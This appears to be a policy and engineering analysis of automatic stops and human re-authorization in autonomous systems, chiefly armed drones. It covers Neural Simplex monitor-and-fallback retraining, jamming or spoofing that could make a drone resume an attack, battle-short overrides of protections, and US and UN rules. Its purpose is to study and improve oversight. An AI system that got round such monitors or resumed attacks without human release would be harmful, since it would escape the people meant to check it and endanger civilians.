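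| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent by radio, but the controller does not hear it. |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

The Tupolev's crew had already started down when TCAS issued a command to climb. A pilot with no official role on the flight pointed out the contradiction twice. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The crew's manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions but also prohibited maneuvers against a TCAS command, and international rules did not clearly establish which took priority.

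The controller reacted more slowly than TCAS and had less information. He was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled his visual conflict warning and the main telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe noticed the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not reach him by phone. The lone controller's instruction came at least a minute too late to keep the required separation. His equipment did not show him the TCAS instructions, so he did not know he was contradicting them.

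Still, the controller's instruction might have worked by itself. The Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed about 1,100 feet below the Boeing if the Boeing's crew had ignored TCAS and stayed at 36,000 feet. The aircraft would also have missed each other if the Tupolev's crew had followed its TCAS instruction to climb. They collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS.

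The BFU recommended that pilots always follow TCAS, whatever the controller says, unless complying is too dangerous. The International Civil Aviation Organization adopted this priority in November 2003, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. The rule suits TCAS because the two aircraft exchange information directly, while the controller's information is always slightly out of date. It would have been a bad rule for the 737 MAX, whose pilots were right to resist the automatic command.

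Drone swarms could recreate the problem. If two drones are coordinating maneuvers to avoid each other and an operator takes control of one, the other will keep flying as if the first were still following the plan. An operator who wants to halt a drone during such a maneuver should therefore stop it from attacking without taking over its flight controls.

### Who answers for the mistake?

A human decision is supposed to give investigators somebody to hold responsible, but it did so only partly after the Patriot shootdowns. The crew that shot down the Tornado had followed the rules. US Central Command found no negligence by the crew, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

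A Washington Post story reposted by the AI Incident Database reports that the military investigation attributed the F/A-18 shootdown to operators at two batteries. An Army board also recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair. The board knew the track was false, but the people at the consoles saw what the computer reported as a ballistic missile and did what the Army had trained them to do. The dead pilot's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold them responsible either.

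The British board named eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, including the computer's criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the planning of aircraft routes. Most of these were the work of people who were not at the battery that night. At Überlingen, the BFU also found that managers had tolerated one-person night shifts for years. With a human halt, it is clear who made the last decision, but that person may have had less influence on the outcome than anyone else involved.

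An automatic stop carries out a decision that identifiable people made earlier. When an onboard system destroys a rocket, investigators can read the rule it applied and ask who wrote and approved it. This works because the rules are few and cover a narrow danger. The Patriot rule that classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile was also on record, but the people who wrote it meant it to cover every such missile in the world and could not have known that it would match a British aircraft descending to land in Kuwait. Only the crew were in a position to notice the error. They had the authority to refuse to fire and a minute to do so, but almost no information that could have given them a reason.

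## Who gives control back after an automatic stop?

A fallback that stops a machine also needs a rule for ending the stop. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched fallbacks, which return control as soon as the machine is no longer about to break a limit, from latched fallbacks, which keep control until a separate release condition holds. The table lists the main release conditions.

| Release condition | Example | What it establishes |
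|---|---|---|
| Danger past | Auto GCAS holds its pull-up until the aircraft will clear the ground | The flight path is safe |
| Fixed time | A delivery robot stays under its fallback controller for a minimum period | The machine has had time to settle |
| Set configuration | A robot returns to the middle of its path | The machine is well away from its limits |
| System reset | A computer restarts while an operator supervises | The software is running afresh |
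| Human decision | VISTA's safety pilot takes over after a safety trip | A person has judged the situation |

Hobbs and colleagues classify Auto GCAS as a temporary latch because it releases itself. The first three conditions depend on the machine's motion or on a clock. A reset may clear a fault without revealing what it was. Only a person can take account of why the machine stopped, and only if they look into it.

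### Why immediate release makes a machine alternate

Suppose a small drone must stay inside a boundary, and a bug makes its neural network fly it straight at the boundary at 5 m/s. The fallback controller flies the drone away at the same speed, and the monitor checks every half second. With an unlatched fallback, the drone backs off 2.5 meters, the network regains control and flies it 2.5 meters forward, and the monitor stops the network again. Ignoring turnaround time, this causes 60 stops a minute.

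Engineers call this chatter. Hobbs and colleagues note that it can wear out moving parts, interrupt other equipment on board and make the ride unpleasant. The usual remedy is hysteresis, setting the release point further from danger than the takeover point. The drone stops once every eight seconds if it has to back off 20 meters before release, and once a minute if it has to fly away for 30 seconds. But the bug is still there, so the network flies at the boundary again after every release.

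Rapid switching can also make a machine unstable even when each controller would be stable by itself, as Jäger and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper on the delivery robot. For example, two controllers might each pull a swinging load back to the center, one of them nine times as strongly as the other. With a little friction, the swing dies away under either one alone. But it grows if the weak controller acts whenever the load moves outward and the strong one acts whenever it moves back. A load that leaves the center at 1 m/s then returns at almost 3 m/s, because the strong controller puts in nine times the energy that the weak one took out. The next half-swing nearly triples the speed again.

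A minimum time under the fallback, called a dwell time, prevents this by letting the machine settle before the next switch. A looser version allows some quick switches as long as the average time between switches is long enough.

In their 2026 paper, Jäger and colleagues replace the fixed time with a condition on the robot's state, so the robot waits only as long as its recovery takes. They use an energy-like function V, as in the earlier damped-spring example, and return control only when V has fallen to a set fraction of its value at the edge of a proven inner region. If V = 1 at that edge and the fraction is one half, a weight at rest must be within 0.65 of the center before control returns, although the region extends to 0.91.

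### Neural Simplex

In early Simplex designs, a controller that issued a dangerous command stayed disabled until somebody re-enabled it manually, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). Phan and colleagues wanted the neural network to finish its mission, so they designed a system that retrains the network while it is disabled and returns control to it automatically.

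Two rules have been proposed for returning control from the fallback controller to the network. Under the first, the monitor simulates the network running the machine for a set number of steps and returns control if the network would not trigger the fallback in that time. The second requires only that the machine be far enough from the switching boundary.

Their simulated rover used the second rule. It could travel at 0.8 m/s and brake at 1.6 m/s², so it needed at most 0.8² / (2 × 1.6) = 0.2 meters to stop. It also had to stay 0.2 meters from any obstacle, plus 0.01 meters to allow for gaps between its sensors, so at top speed the fallback took over about 0.41 meters from an obstacle. The network regained control at 0.81 meters, which left room for five more control steps at full speed. The return rule doesn't affect the safety proof, because the monitor keeps checking every command after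 the network regains control.

Retraining works as follows:

1. While the fallback drives, the network keeps proposing commands, which the machine does not carry out.
2. The software simulates what each proposed command would have done.
3. A command that would have required the fallback gets a large penalty, 20,000 points for the rover. Other commands earn a score based on progress toward the target.
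4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network after every step.

Phan and colleagues did not train the network on the fallback's own commands, because it might have learned to imitate the fallback and lost performance. They had also compared training methods on a pendulum, where networks trained with the fallback's commands substituted for their own mistakes made a dangerous move in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalized for those mistakes made none. This fits Hamilton and colleagues' finding that agents can come to depend on a fallback during training.

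The rover made 10,000 runs through a field of 12 obstacles. The fallback took over in 456 of them and drove for about 71,000 steps in total, each of which produced one retraining update. The researchers then tested the network without the fallback from 1,000 starting points, ending a run if the network gave a command that would have triggered the fallback.

| Version of the network | Would have triggered the fallback | Ran out of time | Reached the target |
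|---|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| After 20,000 retraining updates | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| After 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| After 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |
| After 3 million more updates of ordinary training instead | 78 | 43 | 879 |

Retraining after failures helped far more than ordinary training, even when there was 40 times as much ordinary training. Phan and colleagues attribute this to retraining concentrating on states near the switching boundary, while ordinary training started from random positions.

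The other main test was an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin automatically for people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin can lower blood sugar dangerously, and the pump can't take insulin back out, so the fallback switches the pump off. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network. The fallback stepped in during 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Tested alone from 1,000 starting points, the original network made an unrecoverable mistake every time and the retrained one never did.

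These are large improvements, but the rover was trained and tested among the same 12 obstacles, and the pancreas network performed so badly at first that it had a lot of room to improve. The simulated monitors also had accurate models and complete information about the machine's state. The results show that retraining can remove a network's bad behavior when the monitor correctly identifies it.

### Does "safe again" mean the fault is gone?

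A rover 0.81 meters from the nearest obstacle may still have the fault that made it drive at the last one, just as the pendulum program regained control with its bug intact. Neural Simplex goes further than most designs by trying to change the behavior that caused the stop, but it can return control without proof that the change worked. Under the distance rule, the network gets control back once the rover has enough room, even if retraining has barely begun. The simulation rule tests the current network, but only over a short period.

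In the farm-truck example, retraining on the monitor's penalties can repair only some faults. If the drone's network flies too low, the monitor penalizes it and the network improves. If the network mistakes farm trucks for military ones, a monitor that only checks flight limits gives no penalty, so the network has nothing to learn from. A faulty sensor is worse, because if it sometimes reports an obstacle that isn't there, the monitor penalizes harmless commands and retraining teaches the network to avoid empty space. If the order described the targets badly, changing the network is the wrong repair.

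Retraining in service may also conflict with official advice. The Department of Defense's *UxS Precepts 2021* (2021), a US safety guide for uncrewed systems, advises that newly learned behavior should not affect a system's safety functions until someone has validated it, because the earlier validation no longer holds once the decision logic changes. A possible defense of Neural Simplex is that safety depends on the monitor and the fallback, which retraining does not change. This defense works well for obstacle avoidance and blood sugar control but poorly for target recognition, where the monitor may have no reliable check to make.

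The Department of Defense also warns that if one of several identical machines keeps learning, it may come to behave differently from the others. An investigator who found a fault in one drone could then no longer assume that the others shared it, or that the same repair would work for all of them. One option in the guide is to store what the machine has learned and evaluate it after the mission. Neural Simplex could work that way, but either the old network or the fallback would have to control the machine until somebody approved the new network.

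### Machines that wait for a person

Several industries combine an automatic stop with a human restart. In factories, opening a safety gate stops the machine behind it. Under ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the safety parts of machine controls, a manual reset must be a deliberate act and must not itself start the machine. It only allows the controls to accept a separate start command. The reset button has to be outside the danger zone, where the operator can see that nobody is inside the zone.

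A switch on the gate detects whether the gate is closed, not whether a worker is still behind it. However, the standard ISO 12100 allows some guards to restart a machine when they close, for instance where the space is too small for a person to be inside. So automatic restart is acceptable when the sensor's "clear" signal rules out the danger.

Nuclear plants also investigate automatic shutdowns, called reactor trips, which drop or drive control rods into the core. In February 1983, the automatic trip at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed twice. The first time, an operator happened to shut the reactor down manually at almost the same moment, and nobody noticed the failure. The staff restarted the reactor. Three days later the automatic trip failed again, and the operators shut the reactor down manually after about half a minute. Investigators discovered the first failure only when they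 looked into the second.

At Salem, people ordered the restart, but they had not found the fault. In response, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Generic Letter 83-28 (1983) required plants to show how they analyzed unplanned shutdowns, how they determined that a restart was safe, and what data they recorded to do this. A release button makes somebody responsible, but that person also needs records, time and a procedure to find out what went wrong.

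When a space probe detects a serious fault, it typically enters safe mode. It stops its scientific work, points its solar panels or antenna in a useful direction and waits for instructions from Earth. NASA's New Horizons did this on 4 July 2015, ten days before it flew past Pluto. Engineers found no hardware or software fault on board. The cause was a timing flaw in the commands they had sent, and they had no similar operation planned for the rest of the flyby. Science operations resumed on 7 July. Because the flaw was in the commands, a self-test might have found the spacecraft healthy and missed the problem.

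### Disabling the stop on purpose

The New Horizons team later replaced safe mode with an "encounter mode" for the days around the closest approach. In this mode, the spacecraft would try to correct a fault by itself and rejoin its schedule. A radio signal took about four and a half hours to travel each way, and the spacecraft was moving at nearly 14 kilometers per second. Stopping to wait for instructions would have kept it safe, but it would have covered about 450,000 kilometers in the nine hours before a reply could arrive and might have missed the flyby altogether, ruining the mission.

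Militaries have a similar practice, called a battle short, of short-circuiting a fuse so that it can't cut the power during combat. *Battle Short Mode of Operation*, a page from a technician's manual, describes a switch that keeps a combat computer running when it overheats. Some of these computers sound a horn to warn the crew. On a warship, solid copper bars can replace the fuses in the motors that aim the guns, because a burned-out motor endangers the crew less than a gun that can't return fire. Mission controllers and tracking stations in the Apollo program used battle shorts during critical maneuvers.

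Overriding the protection is reasonable in these cases because the people who do it accept damage to their own equipment, and sometimes some risk to themselves, to avoid a bigger loss. A battle short that overrode a weapon's attack limits would shift the risk to people near the target. But commanders under fire would have the same motive to use it, so designers should expect them to want one.

A partial override can reduce the temptation to switch the protection off entirely. According to Hobbs and colleagues, Auto GCAS has a normal mode and a "min" mode with smaller safety buffers, which lets pilots fly very low without constant interruptions while keeping some protection. Weapon designers could likewise let crews override overheating protection but leave them no way to switch off the limits on targets in the field.

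### One drone, three designs

Suppose an armed drone is flying toward its target area at 50 m/s when it loses reliable navigation. It can still hold its height and heading. A human operator needs 30 seconds to answer a request, but the monitor checks every half second, so automatic reversion starts within 25 meters.

In the first design, the drone continues until the human replies 30 seconds later. At 50 m/s, it flies 1,500 meters in that time. A 10 m/s crosswind that it can't measure would also push it 300 meters off course, which could put it over the wrong village.

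In the second design, the drone locks its weapon and circles, then resumes once its navigation readings have agreed for ten seconds. At a 45-degree bank, the circle has a radius of 50² / 9.8 = 255 meters, and one lap takes 32 seconds. In the third design, the drone circles the same way but resumes only when a human releases it. The drone flies about as far during the 30 seconds as in the first design, but it stays within a circle about half a kilometer across, apart from the drift.

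| | Continue until a human replies | Revert, then resume automatically | Revert, then hold until a human releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the action | After 1.5 km, if the human says stop | Within 25 meters | Within 25 meters |
| Gives somebody time to find the cause | 30 seconds, with the drone still flying on | No | Yes |
| Makes a person responsible for resuming | Only if someone answers | No, apart from those who wrote the rule | Yes |
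| Cost with a working link | Risk to people along the way | Little lost time, but the fault may recur | At least 30 seconds per stop, and an operator's attention |
| Result if the link is jammed | The drone never stops | The drone can resume on false readings | The drone can't resume |

The first design is the worst of the three for safety, and jamming makes it much worse. After ten minutes without a reply, the drone would have flown another 30 kilometers. Designers could make it stop if nobody answers in time, but then it might as well have stopped at the start.

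The main advantage of automatic resumption is that the mission can continue when the link is down. But an opponent who jams the link may also be interfering with navigation. If that opponent can broadcast a false position that looks consistent for ten seconds, the drone unlocks its weapon in the wrong place. Bursts of jamming could also make the drone alternate between circling and flying on.

If a human must release the automatic stop, jamming can cancel the mission. The drone then needs a second automatic fallback, because it can't circle indefinitely. The same crosswind would carry it six kilometers in ten minutes, and its fuel would eventually run out. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007), which the 2021 guide updated, called for a predetermined state whenever an uncrewed system unexpectedly lost its command link. Here that might mean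 flying toward friendly territory by compass with the weapon locked. Some weapons, such as the missile in its last seconds of flight, have no such state.

If the link and navigation recover together, requiring a human release makes the third design about 20 seconds slower than the second, because the person needs 30 seconds and the automatic check needs 10. The difference is large only if navigation recovers while the link stays down. Designers could reduce it by giving navigation and the weapon separate latches. The drone could then resume navigating automatically, correct its drift and fly to a proper waiting area, while its weapon stayed locked until a person released it.

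Either of the last two designs could fit the 2021 guide's advice to treat an uncrewed system as unsafe until a safe state can be verified. The Department of Defense wants a "control entity" to verify the system's state before a task, and defines that entity as a human or software.

### Could automatic resumption restart a fight?

Two weapons that respond to each other can escalate a conflict faster than their operators can follow. The defense analyst Paul Scharre calls this a "flash war" in *Army of None* (2018), comparing it to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading contributed to a collapse in US share prices within minutes. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer argue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) that unforeseen interactions between two sides' autonomous weapons could start or widen a conflict. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020),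 Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at the RAND Corporation reported that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation in a wargame they ran, but one wargame with invented events is weak evidence of how often this would happen.

Automatic resumption can restart such an exchange. Suppose drones from two countries are patrolling a border, and each returns fire when attacked. One mistakes a flare for a missile and shoots, and the other shoots back. Then a burst of radio interference makes both revert to their fallback controllers, and the shooting stops. Ten seconds after the interference ends, both resume with the other still recorded as an attacker, and the firing restarts 20 seconds before either operator could have answered. No person chose either exchange. If both drones had needed a human release, the interference would have created a pause in which the two governments could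 talk.

The flash crash shows that an automatic restart can work. According to the US market regulators' report, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading in a key futures contract for five seconds, and prices steadied when trading resumed. But the exchange stopped everyone in that market at once, and buyers had a reason to return. Scharre points out that no outside authority can pause a war for all sides.

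That is also why a long stop can be dangerous. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that when forces are vulnerable to a surprise attack, each side has a reason to strike first, partly because it fears that the other will. Similarly, an enemy who knows that a country's drones wait 30 seconds after every interruption can cause an interruption and attack during the wait. Each side might prefer that both wait, but neither wants to wait alone, because if only one of the two border drones needs a human release, it circles with its weapon locked while the other shoots at it.

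Schelling's argument is strongest for weapons whose loss would be a disaster, such as a ship's air defense. A country that loses one patrol drone during a halt still has its other forces and can decide how to respond. It can therefore accept long halts for weapons whose loss it can tolerate, as long as soldiers don't depend on them for protection.

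## What do military rules require?

US policy lets a weapon's designers choose between an automatic stop and a human decision when the weapon can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the weapon must then "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement."

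Suppose a commander authorizes a loitering munition to attack tanks in one valley, and the tank it is following drives out of the valley. The munition is not allowed to follow the tank without an operator's approval. It can break off the attack by itself, which is automatic reversion, or circle until an operator extends the area, which is a human halt.

### No human in the loop

The directive sets out how autonomous weapon systems get approval for development and use. These systems need no "human in the loop", a person who approves each attack, and the directive doesn't require one, although many people believe it does. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that this phrase has lacked a clear definition.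 A commander could arguably exercise such judgment entirely before launch, by choosing the area, the kinds of target and the time.

Most new autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Some defensive weapons are exempt. A ship's air defense, for example, can fire at incoming missiles without this review if an operator supervises it and can end an attack before it does unacceptable damage. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. A weapon that gets a waiver must still follow the rule about ending an attack or asking an operator, but the officials don't check that its design does so.

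The Department of Defense wants the risk of unintended attacks reduced to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean never engaging targets. A monitor that held fire at every doubt would therefore be more cautious than the directive requires.

### What changed after 2012

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of the directive, already allowed a choice between stopping and asking, but its wording differed in several places.

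| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon can't meet them | End the attack or "seek" human operator input | End the attack or "obtain" operator input |
| What testing and training must achieve | "Ensure" that weapons behave this way | Provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must not start choosing its own targets | No separate rule |
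| Controls | Trained operators can readily understand them | The same, for instance by showing which actions the operator performs and which the system performs |

The change from "seek" to "obtain" matters most for a drone whose radio link is jammed. Designers could have argued under the 2012 wording that the drone had done enough by sending a request, even if no answer came, but the 2023 wording requires an answer. Dropping the word "human" makes no difference, because the 2023 directive defines an operator as a person.

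The removal of the rule on lost communications has a limited effect. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, so a drone that chose its own targets whenever its link failed would generally need senior approval under either version. Neither version forbids such a design outright, so officials could approve a fallback that makes a weapon more autonomous after a fault than before it.

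The new wording on controls addresses the kind of mistake the Patriot tactical director made in 2003, when he re-authorized the launchers without realizing it. A display that showed which step was the operator's last might have prevented the launch, though the directive leaves designers to work out what it should look like.

Both versions also regulate changes to a weapon's modes after it enters service. Engineers must list the weapon's operating states and how it moves between them, and a change to that list may require new operational tests of the whole weapon. An update that let a drone resume by itself after a stop, when it previously waited for an operator, would be such a change. The policy therefore makes the release condition harder to change later, but doesn't require any particular one at the start.

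### Is the directive under review?

The 2023 directive was still in force in mid-2026, when the Arms Control Association described its review process as the existing one. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since begun to revise the directive. Outsiders have asked for changes, but their requests aren't evidence that an official review is under way. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), for example, argues that the definitions need an update because no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

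The organization around the directive is changing quickly. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, and a memo of 30 November set a deadline of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports milestones for robotics careers, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander, but none for the rules for stopping a weapon. The command's purpose is to field drones quickly, so it will probably push to speed up the slow approval process, though this is a guess.

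### The Senate committee's draft

A directive can be changed by the department that wrote it, whereas a statute binds the department until Congress changes the law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for autonomous weapons into its draft of the defense bill for fiscal year 2027. The draft would write the directive's review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, it would also require that:

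- human operators can supervise the weapon;
- there are methods for intervening or terminating;
- fail-safe mechanisms enable manual control;
- the people in control receive adequate monitoring data;
- the system keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

In its text, the committee largely endorses the Pentagon's plans for such weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Most of the language came from a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it into the draft. The House and Senate must agree on a single text before a defense bill can become law, so the final provisions may differ from the committee's.

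The draft would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This would serve the second purpose of a human halt, helping people find out what went wrong, but it would not delay a weapon's return to action while they investigated. The repository would be more useful if automatic reversions counted as near misses, because investigators could then compare how often fallbacks worked with how often they failed, which the list of Auto GCAS saves doesn't allow.

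The committee would also have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that the weapons work, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

### Could a fallback that never asks a human comply?

A weapon can follow the 2023 directive without handing control to a person, as long as its fallback ends the attack. It is less clear whether the weapon may resume the attack by itself. The table gives the most natural reading of each text for five designs.

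| What the weapon does after reverting | 2023 directive | Senate committee's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the attack for good | Complies | Complies if an operator could also have intervened |
| Waits for an operator | Complies | Complies |
| Resumes by itself, still within its limits | Probably complies | Probably complies if an operator can intervene |
| Resumes by itself after exceeding a limit | Does not comply | Does not comply, since the draft requires weapons to follow Pentagon policy |
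| Ends the attack, then chooses a new target by itself | No explicit rule against it | Probably complies if an operator can intervene |

In the third design, a drone that loses navigation circles until its readings have agreed for ten seconds, then resumes its attack. If it is still inside its permitted area with time left, its makers can argue that it remained able to complete the attack within its limits, so it never had to stop or ask a human.

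The last design exposes a gap in the directive, which requires operator input before a weapon continues "the engagement" but doesn't define an engagement. Suppose a drone breaks off its attack on a farm truck because the truck has left the permitted area, then uses the same faulty software to pick another farm truck inside the area. The second attack is arguably a new engagement, so no operator has to approve it. Senior officials could still refuse to approve the design, because the directive also requires them to check that it minimizes the probability and consequences of failures. But they would have to notice the problem before the weapon entered service.

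The effect of the Senate draft depends largely on what "enable manual control" means. VISTA's safety trips meet any reading of it, because they hand the aircraft to a pilot in the cockpit. When a drone is jammed, nobody can take control of it. It would still comply if the law required only that it have a manual mode. If manual control had to be available at every moment, the law would rule out any weapon that continues without a link, and probably most missiles in their last seconds of flight. That second reading would be hard to reconcile with a bill meant to increase the military's use of these weapons.

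### What the UN talks produced

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The treaty's mine protocol requires scattered anti-personnel mines to self-destruct and self-deactivate. The CCW has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one government can block a decision.

From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. One version, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), called for weapons that can be "deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization. Because of the "and/or", a munition that destroys itself when a timer runs out would meet the measure even if no operator could switch it off, and so would a drone with an off switch but no automatic mechanism.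 The measure did not cover switching a weapon back on.

The same draft would have barred a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including through machine learning during the mission, without human intervention. The rule would have stopped a drone from widening its search area after a fault, but not from resuming its existing mission.

The experts revised the December draft several times before adopting a report by consensus in September 2026. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who favors a treaty, calls the result heavily watered down. The measures in the draft therefore show what governments were discussing, not what they agreed to.

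According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, Türkiye's delegate said shortly before the adoption that the text allowed autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorized earlier, and that references to human control did not mean constant direct control. Under Türkiye's interpretation, a commander who approves a mission with automatic resumption has already made the human decision.

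Another delegation objected to a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. In a session transcribed by the United Nations, it argued that air defense threats arrive within seconds and a human could hardly intervene meaningfully. This is a good argument against requiring a human to initiate every halt, and Patriot's experience with ballistic missiles supports it. It is a much weaker argument against requiring human re-authorization after an attack, when the crew may have minutes or hours before the next one.

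In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross proposes keeping the experts' measures on human control, banning autonomous weapons that target people, and restricting the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A weapon that could attack only tanks would not need to know the bus's recent history, so this restriction avoids some judgments that a monitor can't make. The paper doesn't propose any rule on deactivation or re-authorization.

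### The November 2026 review conference

The treaty's parties met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports these positions:

| Government or group | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary, non-binding norms |
| Russia | Existing laws of war already cover these weapons |
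| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A legally binding protocol |
| Red Cross | Binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" |

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but they did not get one. According to Løvold, a proposal at about two in the morning on the last night was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

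The experts have 2027 and 2028 to write an instrument, and governments will decide afterward whether to make it binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended this as a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The conference therefore left designers of fallbacks without answers on intervention, deactivation and self-destruction for at least two more years.

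### No general duty to re-authorize

Neither the 2023 directive nor the Senate committee's draft, as the Arms Control Association summarizes it, requires a human to re-authorize a weapon after every automatic stop. The December 2025 UN draft had no such measure either. The closest rule is in the directive, which requires a weapon that can't complete an attack within its limits to either end the attack or obtain operator input.

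A Reuters story carried by ThePrint in March 2026 described binding international standards specific to these weapons as "virtually non-existent". The general laws of war still apply, but they place duties on states and people rather than on machines. A commander who learns that a drone is mistaking farm trucks for military ones can't lawfully let it keep attacking them. That duty depends on the commander finding out, and if the drone stops for ten seconds and resumes by itself, there may be no reason for anyone to check it.

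Militaries can require re-authorization without waiting for a law, as commanders did with Patriot in 2003. Such orders can be tailored to one weapon in one campaign and take effect within hours, but another commander can cancel them just as quickly.
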